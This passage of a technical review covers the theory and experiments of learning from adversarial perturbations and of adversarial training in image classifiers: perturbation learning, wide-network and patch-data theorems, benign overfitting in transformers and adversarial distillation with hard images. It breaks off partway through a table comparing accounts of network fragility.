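Some of the kernel features that Tsilivis and Kempe found looked like noise to people but still helped to classify clean images. If an attack works by changing such features, the perturbation should contain information about the class it targets. Perturbation learning tests this by training a network only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the attack's target class, so almost every label looks wrong to a person. The network is then tested on clean images.

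### The experiment

Ilyas and colleagues carried out this test in five steps:

1. Train a network on the clean images in the usual way. This is the source network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image within a small $\ell_2$ radius so that the source network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images from random weights, using standard training, and test it on the original test set.

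The experiments used two kinds of target labels. With random targets, every class is equally likely, so the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its label. With a fixed shift, every image of class $y$ gets the label $y+1$, and images of the last class get the label of the first. The visible content then predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that relied on it would misclassify the test images.

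On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.5, with colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each by about 2.3 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The radius was 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of the ImageNet photographs, sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives accuracy on the original test sets.

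| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks also reached 55% (random targets) and 44% (fixed shift) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs, so the result does not depend on one test set.

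The fixed shift gives cleaner evidence, although its accuracies are lower. With random targets, the attack may add a little of the target class's robust features, and the new network could learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that this leakage yields a small amount of test accuracy. With a fixed shift, the robust features point to the wrong class, so a network that used them would do worse on the test set.

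### Repeating it with a robust source network

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt both training sets using an adversarially trained source network. Perturbations of the same size rarely change this network's predictions, so they should contain little that a network trained on them can use. The networks trained on these sets had a test accuracy of 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with a fixed shift.

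They also tested the fixed-shift networks on test images with labels shifted in the same way. A network scores well on these if it has learned to predict the class that follows the one a person sees.

| Source network | Correct class | Shifted class | Any other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% | 40.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% | 28.7% |

The last column is 100% minus the other percentages in the row. With the robust source network, the new network mostly learned to match the visible content to its wrong label. With the standard source network, the perturbations outweighed the visible content more often than not, but the new network still made many mistakes of both kinds.

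Ilyas and colleagues used the same training set to study why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained five architectures on perturbations made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that reached higher test accuracy were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This would be expected if both effects came from features that different networks share.

### A perturbation as a sum of training examples

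The experiment shows that perturbations contain class information but does not explain how it gets there. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first proof for a simple case. Their network has one hidden layer and two classes, $y=\pm1$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\phi(\langle w_r,x\rangle),\qquad \phi(z)=\max(z,\gamma z),\quad 0<\gamma<1.$$

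The activation is a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope $\gamma$ for negative inputs. Half of the output weights $a_r$ are fixed at $1/\sqrt m$ and the other half at $-1/\sqrt m$. Gradient flow trains the hidden weights on the logistic or exponential loss, with no limit on training time.

The $N$ training examples must be nearly orthogonal. If $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest lengths of an example, every inner product between two different examples must be at most

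$$\frac{\gamma^3R_{\min}^4}{3N R_{\max}^2}$$

in size. Under this condition, a theorem that Spencer Frei and colleagues had proved in 2023 gives the sign of the trained network's output on any input $z$:

$$\mathrm{sign}\,f(z)=\mathrm{sign}\,\langle q,z\rangle,\qquad q=\sum_{n=1}^N\lambda_n y_n x_n,$$

where every $\lambda_n$ is positive. Although the network is non-linear, its decision boundary is a flat surface, and the vector $q$ at right angles to that surface is a weighted sum of all the training examples. With equal weights, it is the vector that Vardi and colleagues used to flip the predictions on a whole training set.

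Now let an attacker push example $n$ towards a target label $y'_n$. The gradient of $\langle q,x\rangle$ with respect to the input is $q$ everywhere, so the strongest $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ is

$$\eta_n=\epsilon\,y'_n\,\frac{q}{\|q\|}.$$

An attack on the network's flat boundary gives every image the same perturbation, with a plus or minus sign depending on the image's target. The perturbation is a weighted sum of thousands of training examples, each with the sign of its correct label, so it may look like noise to a person. The examples are nearly orthogonal, so they do not cancel. Kumano and colleagues also consider an attack that uses the gradient of the network itself, and the perturbation is again a weighted sum of training examples.

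### Two training points

A two-point example with a linear classifier and no threshold shows how the new network recovers the class direction. Let $x_1=(1,0)$ have label $+1$ and $x_2=(0,1)$ have label $-1$. The source classifier has direction $q=(1,-1)$, so it predicts $+1$ when the first coordinate is larger.

A new classifier can first be trained on the perturbations alone, without the original points. For a target of $+1$, the perturbation is $\epsilon(0.71,-0.71)$ with label $+1$. For a target of $-1$, it is $\epsilon(-0.71,0.71)$ with label $-1$. Multiplying each perturbation by its label gives $\epsilon(0.71,-0.71)$ both times. Whatever the targets, the classifier therefore learns the direction $(1,-1)$ and classifies the two original points correctly.

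If the perturbations are added to the points and both labels are flipped, the result depends on the size of the perturbation:

| $\epsilon$ | $x_1$ perturbed, label $-1$ | $x_2$ perturbed, label $+1$ | New classifier's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.65) | $(-1,1)$, wrong on clean data |
| 1 | (0.29, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.29) | $(1,-1)$, right on clean data |

Each point lies 0.71 from the source classifier's boundary. The new classifier recovers the right direction only when the perturbation is long enough to move the points across that boundary and so fool the source classifier. The control with the robust source network fits this pattern, since its perturbations rarely changed the source network's prediction and the new network learned the shifted labels.

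### When the new network agrees with the source network

Kumano and colleagues apply the same boundary theorem to the perturbed training set, assuming that its examples are nearly orthogonal as well. Inserting the formula for $\eta_n$ gives a boundary with two parts. The new network predicts the sign of

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n\,y'_n\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}}_{\text{image term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\epsilon\,\frac{\langle q,z\rangle}{\|q\|}}_{\text{perturbation term}},$$

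where the $\lambda'_n$ are the new network's weights on its examples. The image term comes from the mislabelled pictures. The perturbation term always has the sign of the source network's prediction, because each target $y'_n$ appears twice in it, once in the perturbation and once as the label, and $y'_n\times y'_n=1$.

With random targets, the contributions to the image term mostly cancel, while those to the perturbation term all add up. Theorem 4.2 of the paper states that, as $N$ and the dimension $d$ go to infinity, the two networks agree on an input $z$ with probability at least 99.99%, unless two things are both true:

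- $z$ is strongly correlated with at least one training example, with an inner product of order $d$;
- the inner products of $z$ with all the other examples add up to no more than order $d$.

A clean copy of a training image meets both conditions. The new network has learned a random label for that image, and the image term can make the network repeat that label. Most test images do not closely resemble any single training image, so the exception should rarely affect them.

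The theorem also assumes that the contributions $y_n\langle x_n,z\rangle$ to the source network's prediction do not largely cancel. In effect, it assumes that the source network is fairly confident about $z$, which may not hold for every test image.

The orthogonality condition is more restrictive. If the examples are orthogonal and have the same length $R$, each lies $R/\sqrt N$ from the source network's boundary. The theorem's condition limits $\epsilon$ to less than 1% of that distance, whatever the value of $\gamma$, so the perturbations are far too small to fool the source network on its training images. The new network would learn from many tiny changes that all point the same way, so it would need a large training set. Even for an input that lies along $q$, the perturbation term outweighs a typical image term only with more than about 15,000 examples. Examples with random directions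 would be close enough to orthogonal only in more than two billion dimensions.

Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory restricts $\epsilon$ to order $\sqrt{d/N}$, whereas the radii in practice are typically of order $\sqrt d$. The theorem identifies a mechanism but does not cover the perturbations Ilyas and colleagues used.

### Noise images and attacks on a few pixels

The proof is simpler if the attacker adds the perturbations to noise instead of natural images. Each noise image has independent values between $-1$ and $1$ and a random target label. The boundary has the same two parts, but the image term is now at most of order $\sqrt d/N'$, where $N'$ is the number of noise images. The perturbation term is at least of order $d/\sqrt{N'N}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $d$ exceeds $N'^2$, $N'$ is at least $N$ and both are large, the new network agrees with the source network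 on any given input with probability at least 99.99%. It also classifies all of the source network's training examples correctly, although it was trained only on perturbed noise.

The argument also covers $\ell_0$ attacks, which may change only a limited number of pixels. The attacker changes the pixels where the entries of $q$ are largest. The perturbation is then the same weighted sum of training examples, with the unchanged pixels set to zero. Kumano and colleagues show that for inputs weakly correlated with all the training examples, the perturbation term still dominates if the attacker changes a fixed share of the pixels. Judging by the growth rates in their proof, changing fewer should be enough, as long as the number of changed pixels is well above $d/N$.

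### Simulations and photographs

In the simulations, Kumano and colleagues trained the source network on random inputs with random labels. They then trained new networks on perturbed noise images and measured their accuracy on the source network's training set.

| Dimension $d$ | Noise images | Accuracy with perturbations | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 63% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 80% | 50% |
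| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 65% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 54% | 48% |

Accuracy rises with the dimension and with the number of noise images, as the theorem predicts. In 10,000 dimensions, only about 30 random vectors are orthogonal enough to meet the theorem's conditions, so the best results lie far outside them. The mechanism seems to work with much less orthogonality than the proof requires.

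Kumano and colleagues also repeated the original experiment on the image sets MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Their random targets always differ from the correct class. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | $\ell_2$, random | $\ell_2$, shift | $\ell_\infty$, random | $\ell_\infty$, shift | $\ell_0$, random | $\ell_0$, shift | $\ell_2$ on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
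| MNIST | 92.9 | 38.4 | 89.1 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 0.7 | 27.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8 | 25.1 | 61.4 | 22.9 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1 | 42.8 | 77.2 | 51.5 | 54.9 | 16.8 | 10.2 |

With random targets, networks trained on $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks classify clean data well on all three datasets, and the fixed shift gives lower accuracy in every case. With $\ell_0$ attacks, accuracy is well above chance on CIFAR-10 with random targets, but the network is almost always wrong on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a fixed shift. An accuracy of 0.7% is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so this network must have learned to match the visible digits to their shifted labels.

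Networks trained on the noise images classify clean MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with some success, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise is too different from photographs for the new network to learn features that carry over. The theorem can't capture this explanation, because its network always ends up with a flat decision boundary.

### Wide networks on any data

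Real images are far from orthogonal. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) replaces the orthogonality condition with a requirement that the network be wide, so its results hold for any data distribution. It proves that perturbations contain enough class-specific features for a network to generalize from them, and that networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples make the same predictions as networks trained on correctly labelled clean ones.

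A calculation in the lazy regime shows how width can take the place of orthogonality. Take a two-layer ReLU network that outputs zero before training, and train only its hidden weights. Each hidden unit changes by a weighted sum of the training examples on which it is active. The gradient of the trained network with respect to an input $x$ is then

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_n c_n\,y_n\,k(x,x_n)\,x_n ,$$

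where $c_n\ge0$ measures how much the network has trained on example $n$, and $k(x,x_n)$ is the share of hidden units active on both inputs. In a very wide network with random starting weights, this share depends only on the angle between the two inputs. It is one half for inputs in the same direction, one quarter for inputs at right angles and zero for opposite ones. A perturbation along this gradient is again a sum of training examples with the signs of their correct labels, and the examples can have any inner products.

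If the new network starts in the same way, its output also splits into an image term and a perturbation term. With random targets, the image term grows like $\sqrt N$ because its contributions have random signs. The perturbation term grows like $N$ if the perturbations of different training images all push $z$ towards the same class. The new network and the source network should therefore make the same prediction at $z$ when the training set is large, the perturbations are not too small, and the source network's prediction does not depend on fine differences in angle. With a fixed shift, the image term also grows like $N$, so more data no longer helps.

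### Photographs whose visible content is wrong

The fixed shift is still hard for these accounts to explain. With two classes, it flips every label, so the image term opposes the perturbation term on every input. Kumano and colleagues prove for orthogonal data that the two terms grow at the same rate, and conclude that learning from perturbations remains feasible. But for examples of equal length, the perturbation term is less than 1% of the image term at the radii their condition allows, so the new network would learn the flipped labels, as the two-point classifier did at $\epsilon=0.5$.

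In an appendix, they handle flipped labels by also assuming that each input has a robust and a non-robust part and that standard training uses only the non-robust one. Li and Li's theorem on standard training proves nearly this for patch data, and its growth rule applies directly to the relabelled images. In the simulated example, with one strong patch and fifteen weak ones, an attack of radius 1.2 gives the weak patches the target class's signal at strength 1.2. For the new label, the robust sum is still $2^3=8$, but the non-robust sum rises from 15 to $15\times1.2^3\approx26$. The new network learns the non-robust feature of the target class, which clean images of that class also contain, so it classifies them correctly.

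On this account, the visible content and the perturbation lead to different predictions on clean images under the fixed shift, and the growth rule determines which one the network learns. If the robust sum were larger, the network would learn the shifted labels and get almost every clean image wrong, as happened on MNIST with the $\ell_0$ attack. Accuracy was higher on Restricted ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of target. This would fit the growth rule if Restricted ImageNet's much larger images contained more weak patches for each strong one, but the two data sets also differ in their classes and radii. The patch model doesn't predict the mixed result on CIFAR-10, where the network gave 44% of test images the correct class and 16% the shifted one. It might if the relative size of the two sums varied by class.

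### Whether the data need a non-robust feature

In Kumano and colleagues' simulations, the source network's training data had random labels and no class signal, so the network could only memorize the labels. Its perturbations still passed those labels on to a new network that had seen only noise. Perturbations carry whatever the source network has learned, including memorized sample noise.

The original experiment tested the new network on images that the source network had never seen. Perturbations made of memorized noise could not help with those images, so the 43.7% accuracy with a fixed label shift means that the perturbations contain information that applies to the class as a whole.

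The useful signal in the perturbations need not be a separate weak feature, as it is in the patch model. It could be a sum of robust features, like the sum of cluster centres that fools an averaged network. Ilyas and colleagues point out that their broad definition of a non-robust feature would also admit a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one. Their experiment rules this out as the main explanation, because a new network would learn nothing about the class from an attack on the useless part. It does not rule out a sum whose parts are all useful, so perturbation learning cannot distinguish between the patch and cluster accounts of fragility.

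Some adversarial examples, like the bugs described in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, may carry no class feature, and a new network could not learn the classes from them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes a 2023 argument that non-robust features are shortcuts useful only to networks trained on labels. The original experiment could not have detected this limit, because its source and new networks both learned from labels. *Natural Jammers* also identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes this to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks.

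## When adversarial training generalizes and when it memorizes

Li and Li proved two theorems with opposite conclusions about adversarial training on patch data. In the 2024 theorem, the trained network relies on the robust feature and withstands attacks on new inputs, whereas in the 2025 theorem it withstands attacks only on its training points. Both theorems concern small convolutional networks trained by gradient descent on data with one strong class signal, so the difference must come from their other assumptions.

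| Assumption | 2024 theorem (generalizes) | 2025 theorem (memorizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius $\epsilon$ and signal strength $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ much larger than $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ just below $\alpha$ |
| Ratio $\epsilon/\alpha$ in the simulation | 0.6 | 1 |
| Training attack | one gradient step, may change every patch | exact worst case, only along the signal in the signal patch |
| Other patches | weak class signal plus noise | noise only |
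| Number of filters | polylogarithmic in $d$ | proportional to $N$ |
| Training examples $N$ | polynomial in $d$ | polynomial in $d$ |
| Training loss | attacked inputs only | mixture of clean and attacked inputs |

Both theorems allow any polynomial number of examples, so they don't really differ there. The number of filters matters little, because adding filters raises the largest random starting value for the signal and the noise alike, from about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 filters to about 3.2 with 1,000. The remaining differences are the radius and what the attacker may change.

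### How much signal the attack leaves

Under the cubic activation, a patch's contribution to growth scales with the cube of its strength. An attack that lowers the signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha-\epsilon$ therefore leaves a fraction $(1-\epsilon/\alpha)^3$ of the signal's growth. This fraction is 0.064 at $\epsilon/\alpha=0.6$ and 0.001 at $\epsilon/\alpha=0.9$, the 2025 theorem's radius for $d=100$ ignoring logarithmic factors.

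Whether this is enough depends on how fast the network can memorize instead. Without an attack, memorizing the noise takes about $N(\alpha/\sigma_n\sqrt d)^3$ times as long as learning the signal, where $\sigma_n\sqrt d$ is the length of a noise vector. If the network trains only on attacked inputs and the attack leaves the noise alone, the ratio of the two times becomes

$$G = N\Big(\frac{\alpha-\epsilon}{\sigma_n\sqrt d}\Big)^3 .$$

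When $G$ is well above 1, the network learns enough signal to be robust before it memorizes anything, and when $G$ is well below 1, it memorizes first. The table gives $G$ for the settings of the two simulations, with only the radius varied. In the 2024 data, each class has its own signal, so about 50 of the 100 examples share each signal.

| Setting | $\epsilon/\alpha=0$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
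| 2025: 20 examples, signal as long as the noise | 20 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| 2024: 50 examples per class, signal twice as long as the noise | 400 | 137 | 26 | 0.4 |

Changing the radius alone can move either setting from generalizing towards memorizing, or back. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 divides $G$ by 64, which would take 64 times as many examples to offset. Values of $G$ near 1 don't show which outcome to expect, because the formula drops constants. The formula also assumes the attack is at full strength from the start, which makes learning the signal look less likely than it is in the 2024 setting, where the attack begins weak.

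The 2025 proof contains the same quantity. One of its steps requires $\lambda\eta T(\alpha-\epsilon)^3$ to be at most of order $P\sigma_n^2\sqrt d/\alpha$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the attacked loss, $\eta$ the learning rate, $T$ the number of steps and $P$ the number of patches. Training also has to last long enough to memorize the noise. Together the two requirements give, up to logarithms,

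$$\lambda\, G \;\le\; \sigma_0\,\frac{P\sigma_n^2\sqrt d}{\alpha},$$

where $\sigma_0\approx1/\sqrt d$ is the size of the starting weights. The right-hand side goes to zero as $d$ grows. For any fixed $\lambda$, the proof therefore covers only cases in which $G$ vanishes, and says nothing about what happens when the signal has a fair chance.

One theorem changes little besides the radius. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* uses nearly the same data and the same signal-only attack, and proves that adversarial training generalizes as long as the network can learn the signal in every example. In the proof, the network learns the signal in time of order $1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0)$, up to logarithms, without a clean loss. It could not learn that fast if the attack left only a fraction $1/\sqrt d$ of the signal, so the radius must be well below $\alpha$. The theorem also assumes that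 $\alpha$ is at least about $\sigma_n\sqrt d/N^{1/3}$, which is the condition $G\ge1$ for a radius that leaves a fixed share of the signal.

The radius $\epsilon$ determines whether adversarial training generalizes or memorizes only if the attacker can change the signal but not the noise. If the attacker could shorten every patch by $\epsilon$, and the signal and noise vectors had equal length, the network would learn both more slowly by the same factor, so the radius would not affect which it learns faster.

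### An attack spread over two patches

The restriction to the signal patch also causes a problem at test time. As noted, even a perfect network, whose filters contain only the signal vector $u$, is vulnerable because an attacker can write the opposite signal into a noise patch. The 2025 network shares its filters across patches and uses an odd power $q$, so a negative amount of $u$ in any patch counts against a positive label.

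An attacker who lowers the signal by $a$ and adds $-b$ units of $u$ to one noise patch changes the score from $\alpha^qU$ to

$$\big[(\alpha-a)^q-b^q\big]\,U,$$

where $U$ is the amount of signal in the filters. The score reaches zero when $a+b=\alpha$. The cheapest way to do this is $a=b=\alpha/2$, which has $\ell_2$ length $\alpha/\sqrt2\approx0.71\alpha$. For $q=3$, using more noise patches only makes the attack longer, since cubing shrinks many small amounts more than one large one.

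The perfect network therefore fails on every input once the radius exceeds $0.71\alpha$, and the 2025 theorem's radius is close to $\alpha$. The limit differs for other attacks, and the table gives the largest radius that a network that uses only the signal can withstand when the signal lies along a coordinate axis.

| Score and attack | Largest $\epsilon/\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| 2025 network, signal patch only | 1 |
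| 2025 network, $\ell_2$ attack on the whole input | 0.71 |
| 2025 network, $\ell_\infty$ attack, 2 patches | 0.50 |
| 2025 network, $\ell_\infty$ attack, 16 patches | 0.29 |
| 2024 network with long filters, $\ell_\infty$ attack, 16 patches | 0.06 |

The last row shows the same difficulty that affected the hand-built robust solution in the 2024 paper. The paper's theorem assumes a fixed number of patches and a ratio that shrinks towards zero, which would satisfy the limit for large enough $d$, but the paper's simulation uses a ratio of 0.6.

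If the signal always sits in the same patch, the shared filters are what limit robustness, since a network that looked only at that patch would be robust up to radius $\alpha$. If the signal can be in any patch, the data themselves limit robustness. Take a positive example with its signal in patch 1 and a negative example with its signal in patch 2, and let $n$ be the length of a noise vector. If any remaining patches contain the same noise, the two examples are $\sqrt{2(\alpha^2+n^2)}$ apart. Once the radius exceeds $\sqrt{(\alpha^2+n^2)/2}$, which is about $0.71\alpha$ when the noise is short, an attacker can move both examples to their midpoint, where every classifier must get one of them wrong. If all positions are equally likely, such pairs cover the whole data set, and no classifier has a robust error below one half at that radius.

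### Which attacker the 2025 theorem means

Li and Li define robust test error over every $\ell_2$ perturbation of the whole input, and their theorem says it is at least about one half. This bound is not evidence against memorization, because the network that learned only $u$ does worse when the attacker can perturb the whole input. The proof uses only attacks on the signal patch for both training and test error, so the theorem is best read as a statement about an attacker limited to that patch. A network with filters along $u$ would have no robust error against this limited attacker, on training points or on new ones.

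The simulation can't be used for this comparison because its radius equals the signal strength, which makes the share of growth left zero for any number of training examples. The order in which the signal and noise terms grew is still good evidence for the mechanism. But the low robust test accuracy doesn't show that memorization did harm, because at that radius PGD could in principle defeat even the perfect network on every input.

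The two-patch attack also restricts the robust half of the theorem in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* to radii below $\alpha/2$, because the theorem measures robust test error over the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball. At these radii, the attack leaves at least an eighth of the signal's growth.

### Benign overfitting under attack

Judging by $G$, more data or a stronger signal should allow adversarial training to generalize at a fixed radius. Several proofs of benign overfitting in adversarial training support this, starting with Chen and colleagues' result for linear classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2024 paper by Wang and others extended that result to two-layer networks, with robust test error close to the best possible whether or not the activation is smooth. They say the paper also found that training with too large a radius gives poor results.

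Zhang and colleagues also prove how much data a simplified vision transformer needs under an attack on every patch. The transformer's attention layer gives each patch a weight, and the network adds up the weighted patches. The condition on the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) depends on the attack radius in two steps.

- If $\epsilon$ is at most of order $\alpha/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the width of the attention layer, training resembles clean training. Attention learns to favour the signal patch, and it is enough that $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ exceeds a constant.
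- For larger radii, up to order $\alpha$, the attack cancels the updates to the attention weights. They stay nearly equal, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It then needs $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to exceed a constant divided by the target training loss, and it takes $M$ times as many steps, where $M$ is the number of patches.

For a target loss of 0.01, the second condition requires about a hundred times as many examples as the first. The square replaces the cube in $G$ because the part of the transformer that learns the signal has no power activation to magnify the difference between signal and noise.

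A larger radius therefore makes generalization harder here too, though the theorem guarantees robustness at radii "of order $\alpha$". The constant in that bound can be small. With equal attention weights, the network applies the same linear score to every patch and adds the results, and an attacker can lower the score of every patch. For the two orthogonal signals of Zhang and colleagues, even the best such network fails once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\alpha/(\sqrt2M)$, where $M$ is the number of patches. With 16 patches, that is about 4% of $\alpha$. Their theorem treats $M$ as a constant, as the 2024 theorem did with its number of patches.

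Zhang and colleagues checked the condition by adversarially training transformers on artificial data, with 2 to 22 training examples and signal-to-noise ratios from 0.16 to 16. Heatmaps of clean and robust test accuracy over these two values showed a clear boundary of the form $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=\text{constant}$ between high and low accuracy. Similar experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with noise added to the images, gave consistent results.

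The boundary appeared in a simulation far outside the theorem's assumptions. For a target loss of 0.01, 22 examples and an attention width of 128, the theorem would require hundreds of millions of input dimensions per patch, but the simulation had 1,024. So the rule seems to hold more widely than the theorem proves. The constant in the rule is less clear. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 12, two examples already give $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2=288$, but robustness still improved with more examples, perhaps because the smallest training sets contained too few examples of one class.

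The main weakness of these experiments as evidence on the disagreement between Li and Li's theorems is that the standard $\ell_2$ attack had a radius of only 5% of the signal length. A cubic network would keep 86% of the signal's growth under that attack, so the heatmaps vary the data and the signal in a region where there is little to drive memorization. Zhang and colleagues varied the radius in a separate experiment that tracked the attention weights. They also proved that every classifier has a robust test error of at least 0.25 once the radius reaches the signal length, so no version of benign overfitting would cover the 2025 simulation.

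### Images that no network learns robustly

Real images vary in signal strength, and a few hard ones might be enough to start memorization. Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung tested this in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. They stopped training each model at its best robust test accuracy, before robust overfitting set in, and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified under attack.

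| Architecture | Misclassified by all 60 | Correct in all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Lee and Chung call the images in the middle column robustly unlearnable. They make up 18% of the 50,000 training images for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, and 3% for WRN-34-10, a much larger one. The larger networks get most of these images right, so the images are not simply corrupt. Lee and Chung conclude that smaller networks cannot represent the features needed to classify them.

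That is a plausible reading, but the counts come from training images, and a large network may have memorized some of them by its best epoch. The counts also vary widely by training method. For WRN-34-10, ordinary adversarial training left 2,608 images unlearned, while one form of distillation left 9,682. The distillation results show that a network that leaves more images unlearned need not be worse. The number of images that every model got right was also smallest for the largest network, so the full table does not fit the simple idea that more capacity turns hard images into easy ones.

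In Lee and Chung's theorem, these images correspond to the few training examples whose signal $v$ the network cannot detect. There are between a constant number and about $\log d$ of them, far fewer than $N$, but they are enough to cause memorization. An attacker can use the direction the network memorized from one of them against new, ordinary examples.

Lee and Chung prevent the network from detecting $v$ by keeping every filter orthogonal to it throughout training, and their theorem does not explain why a real network would fail to detect it. The growth rule gives another way to reach the same result. Suppose ordinary images have a signal of 10, a few have only 6.5, and the radius is 6. A filter that gives an ordinary attacked image a response of 1 gives a weak one a response of 0.125, which is about 0.002 when cubed. The loss on the weak images therefore stays close to its starting value,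 and training pushes the network to memorize them even though it can detect their signal. The memorized images here are those for which $\epsilon/\alpha$ is close to 1, as it is for every example in the 2025 theorem.

### How a teacher's confidence changes the outcome

In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on attacked inputs but learns to match the output probabilities of a robust teacher instead of the hard labels. A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student, and some teachers make robust overfitting worse. Lee and Chung trace this to the teacher's confidence on images the student cannot learn.

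Let $z$ be the student's margin on an attacked example and $s$ the probability that the teacher gives to the right label. The slope of the distillation loss in $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}-s .$$

On an example with the invisible signal, the student starts near $z=0$, where the first term is one half. A confident teacher has $s$ close to 1, so the slope is about $-\tfrac12$, and the student can respond only by fitting noise. An undecided teacher has $s=\tfrac12$, so the slope at $z=0$ is zero and there is nothing to fit. If $z$ then moves away from 0, the slope pushes it back.

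According to the theorem, with a confident teacher, the student's gradients on these examples match those of ordinary adversarial training almost exactly, and the student memorizes. With an undecided teacher, the noise stays at its starting size and the robust test error goes to zero. This guarantee holds for a limited time, but at the sizes used in the 2025 simulation, that time would be about 50 times as long as memorization takes. The undecided teacher succeeds because it cannot detect $v$ either, whereas the confident teacher is robust on both kinds of example.

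To vary the share of hard images directly, Lee and Chung then built training sets from CIFAR-10 images that every ResNet-18 had learned and replaced up to 20% of them with images that none had learned. As the share rose, robust test accuracy fell for ordinary adversarial training and for distillation from a confident teacher. It stayed stable for distillation from an uncertain teacher, and the student's robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as one would expect if the student did not fit the hard images. The same pattern appeared in their simulation of the theorem.

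They also measured each teacher's entropy on the hard images, which is zero when the teacher is completely certain and 2.30 when it gives ten classes equal probability. The table compares students of two teachers, with results averaged over five distillation methods.

| Result for the student (%) | Teacher entropy 0.06 | Teacher entropy 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test accuracy | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| Robust test accuracy (AutoAttack) | 40.7 | 50.6 |
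| Gap between robust training and test accuracy | 53.2 | 28.1 |
| Fall in robust test accuracy from best to final epoch | 7.2 | 0.5 |

The two teachers differ in architecture and training data as well as entropy, so comparing them is weak evidence on its own. But across a wide collection of public robust models, teachers with higher entropy on the hard images tended to have better students, while teachers with higher robust accuracy tended to have worse ones. There is strong evidence that hard images cause much of robust overfitting, but it is still unclear whether they are hard because the student cannot represent them.

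### A sweep that could settle it

The simplest test would be to rerun the 2025 simulation while varying the radius, the number of examples and the signal strength separately. With signal and noise vectors of equal length and training on attacked inputs only, setting $G=1$ puts the switch from memorizing to generalizing at about 3 examples for a ratio of 0.3, 16 for 0.6 and 1,000 for 0.9. Doubling the signal at a ratio of 0.9 should lower the last number to about 125. If the switch followed these values, up to a common constant, the two theorems would describe two ends of one scale. Otherwise, something else in the table of assumptions would have to explain the disagreement.

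Each run in such a sweep should include a control network whose filters point along $u$. The share of attacks that succeed against the control measures how much of the failure is unrelated to memorization. For ratios above 0.71, the comparison should use the attack on the signal patch, because only that attack distinguishes the two networks. Repeating the runs with a training attack that may also change the noise would then show whether memorization still occurs.

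We don't know $\alpha$ for photographs, but the radius is easy to change. One could repeat Lee and Chung's count of unlearnable images with the same architecture at radii such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. If the images are unlearnable because a ResNet-18 cannot represent their features, about the same images should stay unlearnable as the radius shrinks, whereas if their signals are just weak, most of them should become learnable.

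## Whether fragility comes from the data or from training

The theorems on standard training also differ on why networks become fragile. In Li and Li's patch data, every example has both a strong and a weak signal of its class, and the network learns the weak one. Frei and colleagues' cluster data contain only strong signals, and the network becomes fragile because training adds them together.

### What exactly is in dispute

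Both accounts accept that a fragile feature exists. In the cluster data it is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by the sign of its class, and Frei and colleagues prove that this sum alone is enough to label almost every example correctly. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature, which covers this sum, is too broad to settle anything, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

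The accounts differ on whether the fragile feature is a separate part of the data. In the patch model, one can delete the weak signal without changing the strong one, but in the cluster data, the fragile feature consists of strong signals.

| Question | Weak signal in the data | Averaging of strong signals |
|---|---|---|
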